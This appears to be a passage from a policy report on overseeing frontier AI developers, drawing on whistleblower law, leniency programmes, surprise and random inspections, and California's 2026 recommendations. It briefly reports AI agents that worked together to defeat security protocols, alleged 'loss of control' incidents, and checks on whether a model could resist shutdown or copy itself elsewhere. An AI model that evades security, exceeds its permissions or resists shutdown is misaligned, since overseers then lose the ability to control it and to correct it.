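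Inspectors would choose chips at random from the registry, confirm their serial numbers, read their logs and look for tampering, on site or at a neutral location. A missing chip would be as informative as a suspicious log. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* estimates that, with 10 million chips worldwide, a 90% chance of catching any training run of about 10²⁵ operations would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

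The monitoring equipment needs inspecting too. An auditor has to know that nobody has bypassed a power meter with a hidden cable or connected a generator behind it. The developer will worry that the meter is being used to spy on it. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident casings to protect the auditor, and would let a data centre's owner open a random sample of the devices, as the IAEA's arrangements allow. AAL-4, the highest assurance level for audits of AI developers, would depend on such equipment, much of which nobody has yet built or tested against a determined opponent.

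## People inside who report

An auditor can infer from a gap in a computing ledger that an AI developer ran something it didn't declare, but an engineer who worked on the undeclared model can tell her what it does, where it runs and who approved it. An auditee can also weaken or remove the traces most tests look for, such as a hormone in urine or unexplained hours on a chip, more easily than it can remove what its staff know. A Volkswagen employee who ignored the company's script told CARB what years of roller tests had missed, and Russian insiders exposed much of what happened at Moscow's anti-doping laboratory.

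### How many people can keep a secret

If n people know about a covert practice, and each has an independent probability q of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 2%, the chance grows quickly with the number of people and the number of years.

| People who know | Chance of a report within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
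| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |

A scheme that needs many participants is therefore fragile. But people in the same company have the same managers and fears, so their decisions aren't independent. Suppose that in half of all companies nobody dares to report, and in the other half each person has a 4% chance of reporting each year. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 50 people reports within a year falls from 64% to 44%, and it can't exceed 50% however long the scheme lasts.

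Volkswagen engineers objected to the software in 2006, but no employee is known to have told regulators about it before August 2015. If just 20 people had known for those nine years, and each had independently had a 2% chance of reporting it each year, at least one report would have been about 97% likely. Either the true chance was much lower, or everyone kept quiet out of the same fear.

An auditee can also involve only a few people in a violation. Training a frontier model in secret would take a large team, but one engineer may be able to loosen a filter. As companies automate more of their work, fewer employees may know what any particular system is doing.

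### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. No group exposed more than a fifth of them.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators other than the SEC | 13% |
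| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |

Employees exposed more of the frauds than the auditors or the SEC, who were responsible for looking for them. Financial rewards help explain when employees came forward. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30% of the money recovered. The Act matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from those industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

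People who reported often suffered for it. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Some had to leave their industry or their town.

Tips exposed 43% of the 1,921 fraud cases that members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners described for its 2024 *Report to the Nations*. More than half of the tips came from employees, while external auditors found only 3% of the cases. Most of the cases involved people stealing from their own employer, so the company usually wanted to know, but an employee who reports the company itself has more to fear.

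Both studies cover only frauds that somebody discovered. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated how much fraud goes undetected. When Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. The economists concluded from the extra frauds that emerged at those companies that insiders, auditors and all other sources together normally expose only about a third of corporate fraud. Insiders expose more of it than auditors do.

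### Paying for reports and forgiving the first to confess

Since 2010, the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) tested whether this deterred accounting fraud by comparing companies for which such rewards were new with companies already exposed to similar rewards under state laws. They estimated that the programme had reduced the probability of fraud by 12 to 22%. Like any estimate of fraud, this relies on frauds that somebody detected.

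A reward set as a share of the penalty would do little under the new AI laws, because their fines are small. A 30 per cent reward from Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation would be $300,000. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but few employees could count on that. To reward AI whistleblowers effectively, a legislature would need much larger fines or a fixed payment.

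Competition authorities encourage reporting by waiving fines instead of paying rewards. When firms form a cartel by secretly agreeing on prices, the first to confess can escape its fine. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way in 2016, while the European Commission fined the other cartel members €2.9 billion in total.

Suppose four firms fix prices. Each gains 30 by continuing, but if they are exposed, each loses that gain and pays a fine of 90. By Becker's condition, each firm should continue while the chance of exposure is below 25% (30/120). If only the regulator can expose them, with a probability of 10%, all four continue. The regulator then promises to waive the fine for the first firm to confess. A firm that thinks each of its three partners has a 7% chance of confessing estimates the total risk of exposure at 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.93³), so it does better to confess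 first. The promise works by making the partners distrust one another, even if none of them had intended to confess.

After the US Department of Justice made leniency automatic for qualifying firms in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. Nathan Miller (2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose around that time and then fell below its earlier level, which is consistent with the programme first exposing existing cartels and then deterring new ones. Laboratory results are more mixed. In an experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2012), leniency deterred cartels from forming but made the surviving ones more stable, and prices fell to the competitive level only when the experimenters also paid a reward for confessing.

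A covert practice at an AI developer would often involve only that company, so there might be no partner that could confess first. Leniency could still go to individuals, or to whichever confessed first to a false report, the developer or its auditor.

### What made Lance Armstrong's teammates speak

Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times from 1999 to 2005. He claimed to have passed 500 or more drug tests. The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) put the number at fewer than 300, of which cycling's international federation conducted about 215 and USADA fewer than 60. None of the tests led to a sanction. A 1999 test found traces of a corticosteroid, but his US Postal Service team produced a prescription that its masseuse, Emma O'Reilly, later described as backdated. There was no approved test for EPO until 2000, and no reliable test for transfusions of an athlete's own blood.

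USADA banned Armstrong for life in August 2012 and published its reasoned decision that October. The decision relied on sworn testimony from 26 people, 11 of them former teammates. They described what they had seen and done with him over several years, which urine tests could not show.

Floyd Landis was the first of Armstrong's teammates to give the authorities a detailed account of the doping, in emails to cycling officials in 2010. He was easy to attack because he had lost his own Tour title for doping and had denied it for years. Armstrong told reporters, "It's our word against theirs. I like our word." But federal prosecutors opened an investigation and called other riders, who risked prison if they lied under oath. The prosecutors dropped the case in February 2012 without charging anyone, but by then several riders had told the truth and could not deny it later without contradicting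 themselves.

USADA then offered leniency. Six riders who admitted doping received six-month bans, mostly outside the racing season, instead of the usual two years. Armstrong's lawyers said the agency had bought the testimony with favourable deals. USADA had expected this objection and had collected evidence that didn't depend on the riders, including records of more than $1 million in payments to a doctor who had been banned for helping athletes dope. Armstrong declined to contest the case at a hearing, so nobody cross-examined the witnesses. In January 2013, he admitted on television that he had doped.

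Landis also had a financial motive. Because the Postal Service belonged to the government, he could sue Armstrong under the False Claims Act, and he received $1.1 million when Armstrong settled in 2018. His motive didn't make his account false, but it was a good reason for USADA to get testimony from ten more teammates.

### Legal protection for AI workers

Sayidali and colleagues explain that existing whistleblower law often doesn't help AI staff because it generally protects people who report lawbreaking, while much of what worries AI researchers is dangerous but legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024.

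| As of December 2026 | Whom it covers | What they may report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Contractors, other staff, smaller dangers |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, suppliers' staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Dangers that break no rule, staff employed outside the EU |
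| US federal law | No protection specific to AI | Mainly violations of existing laws, such as securities fraud | Most AI safety concerns |

SB 53 protects some reports about lawful conduct, since an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists. But the danger has to meet the state's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A software engineer outside the safety team who notices an undeclared model has none of these protections and must rely on California's general whistleblower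 law, which is mainly about illegal conduct. The recommendations that Governor Newsom published in November would widen the protection.

The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer can use it anonymously and still exchange messages with officials. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but the directive may do little to protect her if her employer fires her under American law.

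Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would fill two of the main gaps by covering contractors and former staff, and by protecting reports that a company had failed to respond to a specific danger to public safety, even if no law required a response. If Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shape of their AI legislation is still unclear. Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill that would also protect whistleblowers but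 would override some state AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Even a good law against retaliation is hard to use, because employers rarely admit to retaliating. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a risky product. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They add that outsiders have almost no way to establish the real reason.

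### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes what led to the dismissals. After a news site published an article about the design of OpenAI's model Astra, the company began looking for the source. It suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher METR had hired to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, the company dismissed them in simultaneous meetings.

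OpenAI calls the matter a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also says it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

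The researchers say these reasons are pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. Balesni wrote that the company said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from the three to the company's safety bodies, explains that she had needed the access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

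All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Greenblatt denies being the source of the article.

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled or which rules they broke, and the three say it never told them in writing. Nobody has publicly identified the source of the article. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, since they might have proved either side right. thezvi, who distrusts OpenAI's account because of the company's record, accepts that an employer may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence.

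On 29 October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply by early December. The lawmakers' letter also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

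The public evidence doesn't show whether the dismissals were retaliation, but they may discourage other staff from speaking up either way. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has a stake in the matter, but employees who can't tell what led to a dismissal have good reason to avoid anything that might have.

### False reports, trade secrets and guarded meetings

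Some people who report are wrong, and others want money or revenge. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Rewards don't seem to make this much worse, since a whistleblower normally gets paid only if the case succeeds. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits under the False Claims Act and to a larger share that ended in a settlement. However, a percentage reward can tempt someone to wait while the fraud, and with it the reward, grows.

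An overseer can treat a report as a reason to look for other evidence. Suppose that 5% of developers have an undeclared model, and that a certain kind of report is ten times as likely from staff at those developers as from staff elsewhere. One such report raises the probability of an undeclared model from 5% to 34%, which justifies an inspection but not a penalty. A second, independent report raises it to 84%. If the second person is only repeating what she heard from the first, the probability stays at 34%. The overseer should therefore ask each person how they know, and use their answers to choose which logs to open.

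Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A developer could lose years of research if an employee passed on the design of a model, even out of sincere concern about safety. Reporting confidentially to a regulator exposes much less than talking to a journalist. Since 2016, US law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, or disclosures to METR, which is a private nonprofit.

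Some managers also worry that staff will stop speaking frankly in meetings if any colleague might report what they say. Companies can fairly expect to discuss half-formed ideas in private, and SB 53 leaves room for this by protecting reports of serious danger rather than every disagreement. But secrecy doesn't guarantee frankness. At Boeing, a concern that an authorised representative raised internally in 2016 never reached the FAA.

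### Agreed rules for talking to auditors

Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has such a rule for the METR employees it admitted in October. According to The Wall Street Journal, staff should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, that the company considers especially likely to leak. An engineer can apply this rule without guessing, but a violation can be hidden in an excluded category, so someone the developer doesn't control should be able to see the excluded material.

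OpenAI's November agreements are more restrictive. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Either way, the company learns who wants to talk, which may deter employees who have something to report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they could see what employees tell each other.

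An auditor can protect a source by talking to many people who have nothing to report. If she privately interviews a random 60 of 600 employees, and five of the 600 know about an undeclared model, she has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of interviewing at least one of them. If one of them tells her, managers see only that she interviewed 60 people. The protection is weaker if very few employees know about the practice, because managers can guess the source from the content of the tip. The auditor should therefore use the tip to find a log or a second witness, and base her published finding on that.

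The rules should also specify how staff and auditors communicate. They could use a channel that keeps a complete encrypted record, which neither the developer nor the auditor could open alone. If the developer later accused an employee of leaking secrets, an independent arbitrator could read the messages and decide whether the accusation was true. California's lawsuit over OpenAI's agents may offer a cruder substitute. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers could question current and former staff under oath, as federal prosecutors questioned Armstrong's teammates.

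## Surprise, random selection and penalties: what field evidence shows

An overseer may learn where to look from an insider's tip. Without one, she has to decide whom to inspect, how often, and whether to give notice. Researchers have studied how these choices affect behaviour, using evidence from air monitors, drug factories, village roads and polluting plants.

### Cleaner air on monitoring days

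Between 2001 and 2013, about 42% of US monitors measuring airborne particles ran only one day in six. The EPA published each year's monitoring days in advance. Counties whose readings exceeded national limits faced stricter controls on their factories and could lose funding for new roads, so local officials had a reason to want clean air on those days.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used a satellite that passed over at about 10:30 every morning, whether or not the monitor below was running. Near 1,193 monitoring sites, the satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's average reading in the previous month had been above the annual limit, but there was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean.

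Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to respond to the schedule. He found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured other pollutants on the same schedule but had no legal limit to meet. At 490 sites where a monitor closed, an earlier gap of about 2% disappeared. Pollution rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitoring days rather than moving it to other days.

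The satellite couldn't show who was responsible. Zou suspects local governments had a role, because factories don't usually know how close their county is to the limit. Cities can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to start one on a monitoring day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't explain the whole gap. Issuing the extra warnings was legal and arguably good for public health, but it made the official readings less typical of the air people breathed.

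A small gap can change a verdict. The limit on the average level of fine particles was then 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a county's air was 7% dirtier on unmonitored days and its monitor showed an average of 14.5, the true average was about 15.3. (The satellite sees the whole column of air above a site, so its percentages may not carry over exactly to ground level.)

Monitoring more often reduced the gap. At sites that monitored one day in three, it was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou found signs that some of those places were still responding to the schedule. Running a monitor every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. Choosing one day in six at random would have required no extra samples, but the EPA kept a fixed cycle to avoid the added administrative cost.

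An operator can also switch a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. In an interview on Resources Radio, Zou described how the US Acid Rain Program, which limits emissions from power plants, discourages this. If a plant's data are less complete than required, the regulator fills each gap with the highest recent reading. A plant that has recently recorded 40, 45 and 50 gets 50 for a missing day, so it benefits from a shutdown only if the real figure would have been above 50. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to a ledger of computing time by counting every unexplained hour as undeclared training.

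### Unannounced visits to Indian drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspects drug factories in the United States unannounced, but it has often given foreign factories that supply Americans weeks of notice. From January 2014 to July 2015, it tried unannounced or short-notice inspections in India. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections that ended in the most serious finding, that the FDA should take official action, rose by almost 60%.

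If the inspectors visited similar factories before and during the trial, and were equally thorough, then advance notice had let factories hide about three in eight of the serious cases (1 − 1/1.6). But the FDA didn't choose at random which factories got notice. It was also paying more attention to Indian manufacturers after one of the largest, Ranbaxy, pleaded guilty in 2013 to American charges over adulterated drugs. Some of the increase may therefore have come from closer scrutiny or from choosing riskier factories to inspect. Eban's figure supports surprise inspections, but it is much weaker evidence than Zou's study.

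The FDA announced in May 2025 that it would use unannounced foreign inspections more widely. It said it had been finding serious problems more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign factories had time to prepare.

### Audits that are certain, and audits by lottery

The economist Benjamin Olken (2007) tested audits announced in advance. His experiment covered 608 villages on Java, Indonesia, that were about to build a road with government money. In some of them, chosen at random, officials learned before construction that central government auditors would definitely check the project. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%.

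Corrupt officials could keep money by buying less rock and sand than they claimed, or by inflating prices and wages. Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate the materials in them. He combined these estimates with local prices and wages to calculate what each road should have cost, then compared that with the village's reported spending. About 28% of the spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk. The promise of an audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points, or almost a third.

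The audit worked even though the villages were told in advance, because the evidence was still in the ground when the auditors arrived. An official who had bought too little rock couldn't fix the road for a day, whereas a city can briefly clean its air. Surprise matters most when evidence of a violation disappears quickly, or when the auditee can suspend the violation during a visit. A developer that switched off a safety filter for a week might leave no trace a month later unless it had lodged a commitment to its logs, in which case an audit on a known date could still expose it.

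About a fifth of the spending went missing even when an audit was guaranteed. An auditor who finds untidy accounts often can't prove theft, so the risk of punishment was well below 100%. Officials also seem to have found another way to benefit, because more of their relatives got jobs on the audited projects.

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries to choose municipalities and audit how they spent federal money. A public draw makes it hard for a mayor to bribe his way off the list, and it shows everyone that the risk of an audit is real. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. They found that the earlier audit had reduced corruption by about 8% and raised the likelihood of later legal action by about 20%. They attribute most of the deterrence to fear of non-electoral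 consequences such as legal action.

That comparison measures the effect of a past audit on a municipality, but the threat of a future audit affects many more municipalities. Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig (2018) studied a randomised experiment in which the government raised some municipalities' yearly audit risk by about 20 percentage points. The share of public purchases with irregularities fell by about 17 percentage points, but they found no improvement in the quality of local health services.

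### Why doubling inspections in Gujarat achieved little

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2018) ran a second experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, separate from their changes to auditors' pay. They doubled the inspection rate at a random half of 960 plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better than the others.

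The regulator had already been choosing its targets well. The economists estimate that when inspectors chose where to go, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while the plants the inspectors expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The extra random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own visits did. In the economists' model, targeted inspections cut pollution by three times as much as the same number of random ones. That factor depends on the model's assumptions, because the experiment added random visits without replacing any targeted ones.

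The same pattern appears in a hypothetical example where 100 of 1,000 plants pollute severely and the regulator's list of 200 suspects includes 80 of them. Inspecting the whole list catches those 80. Inspecting another 200 plants, drawn at random from the remaining 800, would catch about five more.

Penalties also mattered. The regulator rarely punished plants that were only slightly over the limit, so an extra visit to one of them raised the probability of detection but not the expected fine. In Java, by contrast, few villages had felt watched before, and their risk of an audit rose from almost zero to certainty. Both results make sense if the effect of an extra inspection depends on how much it adds to the expected penalty. The earlier pay experiment fits this explanation too, since its pollution cuts also came mainly from the dirtiest plants.

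Random inspections can help against concealment. Regulators choose suspects by visible signs such as a plant's size, its past readings or its neighbours' complaints, and someone who hides a violation tries to avoid leaving any. In the example, the 20 severe polluters that look clean would never be inspected if the regulator visited only listed plants. Random visits to a quarter of the unlisted plants would give each of these polluters a 25% chance of inspection. With a perfect test and a fine nine times the gain, a chance of just over 10% is enough to deter a violation, so the visits could work even if inspectors rarely found anything.

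Regulators' judgement also varies in quality. Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2023) studied American workplace safety inspections, some of which the regulator assigned at random. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years. The researchers estimated that the regulator could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using a statistical model to choose the workplaces. The random inspections made this estimate possible because they showed what happened at workplaces that inspectors might not have chosen.

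### What each design needs in order to work

A surprise inspection fails if the auditee can delay or refuse entry. An FDA inspector can't force entry to a factory in India, but American law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker delays or refuses an inspection, which lets the FDA block imports of it. An AI evaluator whose contract requires her to book each visit has no comparable power. Standing access to the offices and logs would preserve surprise better than a promise of short notice, because staff can delete a file in minutes.

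Brazil could choose municipalities to audit by fair lottery because the government had a complete list of them. A developer's list of its models may be incomplete, so an auditor would do better to pick chip serial numbers or hours of computing time at random and ask what each was used for.

Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. An additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills began to take the regulator seriously. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. An AI regulator would oversee only a handful of frontier developers, so it would have few chances to build such a reputation, and its first response to a violation would matter a great deal.

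Targeting inspections well takes good information, which Gujarat's inspectors had from years of visiting their plants. Nobody has comparable experience with undeclared models, and only a few of the incidents at AI companies are public. Until that changes, an AI overseer has more reason than Gujarat's inspectors did to choose some inspections at random instead of relying on her own suspicions.

### California's recommendations

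California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom issued in September 2026, cited AI agents that had worked together to defeat companies' security protocols. It led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that a state agency wrote with advice from four outside experts and that Newsom released on 18 November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set minimum standards, and licensed verification organisations would turn them into tests and carry out continuing assessments.

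| Recommendation | What it could help expose | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks through training, development and deployment | Safeguards that a developer loosens after launch | Models and chips that the developer never declared |
| Unredacted findings for the state | Problems that a developer would have cut from a public report | Anything the verifier didn't see or write down |
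| State assignment of verifiers | Problems that a verifier might ignore to keep a client | Violations too faint for an honest verifier to find |
| Incident reports within 48 hours | Incidents that the developer recognises and admits | Incidents that staff misclassify or keep quiet |
| Protection for contractors and former employees | Practices known to people who aren't on the current staff | Practices that very few people know about |
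| Emergency shutdown orders | Nothing new, since the state must already know of the danger | Any danger the state hasn't heard of |
| Reports on computing used to automate AI research | A large shift of resources into such research | Research under a misleading label |

Licensing alone didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest, and the threat of losing a licence works only if somebody checks the verifiers' work. Having the state assign verifiers is better supported by evidence, although the Gujarat experiment combined assignment with other changes. CalMatters reports that the state should only "consider" this step. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supportive reactions, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI notes that the report lets the legislature decide who selects and pays the verifiers. If the legislature let developers keep choosing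 their verifiers, it would leave out the best-supported part.

The air monitor evidence supports checks at every stage, since the pollution gap disappeared where measurement was daily. A verifier who is always present doesn't need to arrive by surprise, but she would need to be able to examine any declared system on any day. If she saw each model only at agreed milestones, her checks would be closer to the one-day-in-six schedule. The recommendations CalMatters lists don't include unannounced inspections, random selection of what verifiers examine, or back-checks by a second team. Lawmakers could add all three at little cost compared with that of the verifiers themselves.

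The recommendation on unredacted findings would close a gap in METR's investigation at OpenAI, where the company could remove non-public information from the report. Gujarat's experience suggests that the state also has to act on what it learns. Wiblin describes another rule that may matter more, which would require companies to prove that they comply. If they couldn't, a court could make such proof a condition of further development. Like the Acid Rain Program's rule for missing readings, this would stop a developer from benefiting from missing evidence.

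The 48-hour deadline, down from 15 days, would give developers less time to tidy their records and help officials respond to a danger that is still spreading. But it wouldn't make a dishonest developer report an incident. The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. According to Wiblin, California's plan would require developers to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a narrower federal bill, which covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test with an unreleased model, so that bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

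Wider whistleblower protection would mainly improve targeting. A former employee can speak without risking her job, and contractors may know about work that a company keeps away from its own safety staff. A tip is more useful if the state can send a verifier to check it at once, so this recommendation depends on the one about access.

A shutdown order is meant to limit harm, but developers may also treat it as a penalty. UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. A developer that expects a shutdown has more to lose from reporting an incident honestly, so it could be more likely to hide one unless hiding it would have worse consequences. The proposal reduces this problem by requiring the least restrictive measure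 that removes the threat and by ending the order when the danger has passed. Companies would also have to maintain a tested plan for shutting down their own models. According to Wiblin, an independent evaluator would check this shutdown plan, including whether a model could resist or copy itself elsewhere.

The state could also cap the share of a company's computing power used for AI research done by AI systems. Companies would report that share every quarter. Compute accounting could confirm the total, but it wouldn't reveal that a developer had relabelled a tenth of its work from "AI research" to "product testing", because the total would stay the same. Wiblin therefore urges lawmakers to define AI research so that companies can't avoid the cap by relabelling it.

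### Objections and the position in December

Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by the report's contribution on independent evaluation. His statement doesn't endorse every recommendation, and Anthropic's own draft federal bill would override some state laws. Developers' objections to deep access are especially strong for unredacted findings. A state agency that held detailed reports on every frontier developer would be an attractive target for thieves, so it would need security comparable to the developers' own.

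Wiblin, who supports the plan, expects any lawsuits to argue that it restricts free speech, regulates conduct outside California, or lets officials shut down a model without due process. Immediate shutdown is the most vulnerable to the due process argument, which is presumably why the plan provides for court review. He also warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every company in depth. Requiring audits before there are enough evaluators could lead to many superficial audits.

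Broadband Breakfast reports that a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would, as introduced, stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to a summary that one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, released on 19 November, the bill would instead keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. She had not yet published bill text that matched the summary.

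None of California's recommendations had become law by early December. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation that he wanted passed before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislative calendar made that unlikely. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) reports that all bills from the previous session had lapsed on 30 November, and that the new legislature planned to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office.

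According to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills. He didn't name them, but Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. Newsom planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could start preparing. This can save time later, but the new duties on developers need legislation.

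Wiblin says an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats have that many seats, although they might have to weaken the bill to keep every vote. CalMatters reports that a law passed in a special session could also take effect immediately. Wiblin says it would take effect about three months after the session ended, which matches the state constitution's general rule.

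Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. In his statement, he didn't mention the cap on automated research, wider protection for whistleblowers, or who would choose the verifiers.
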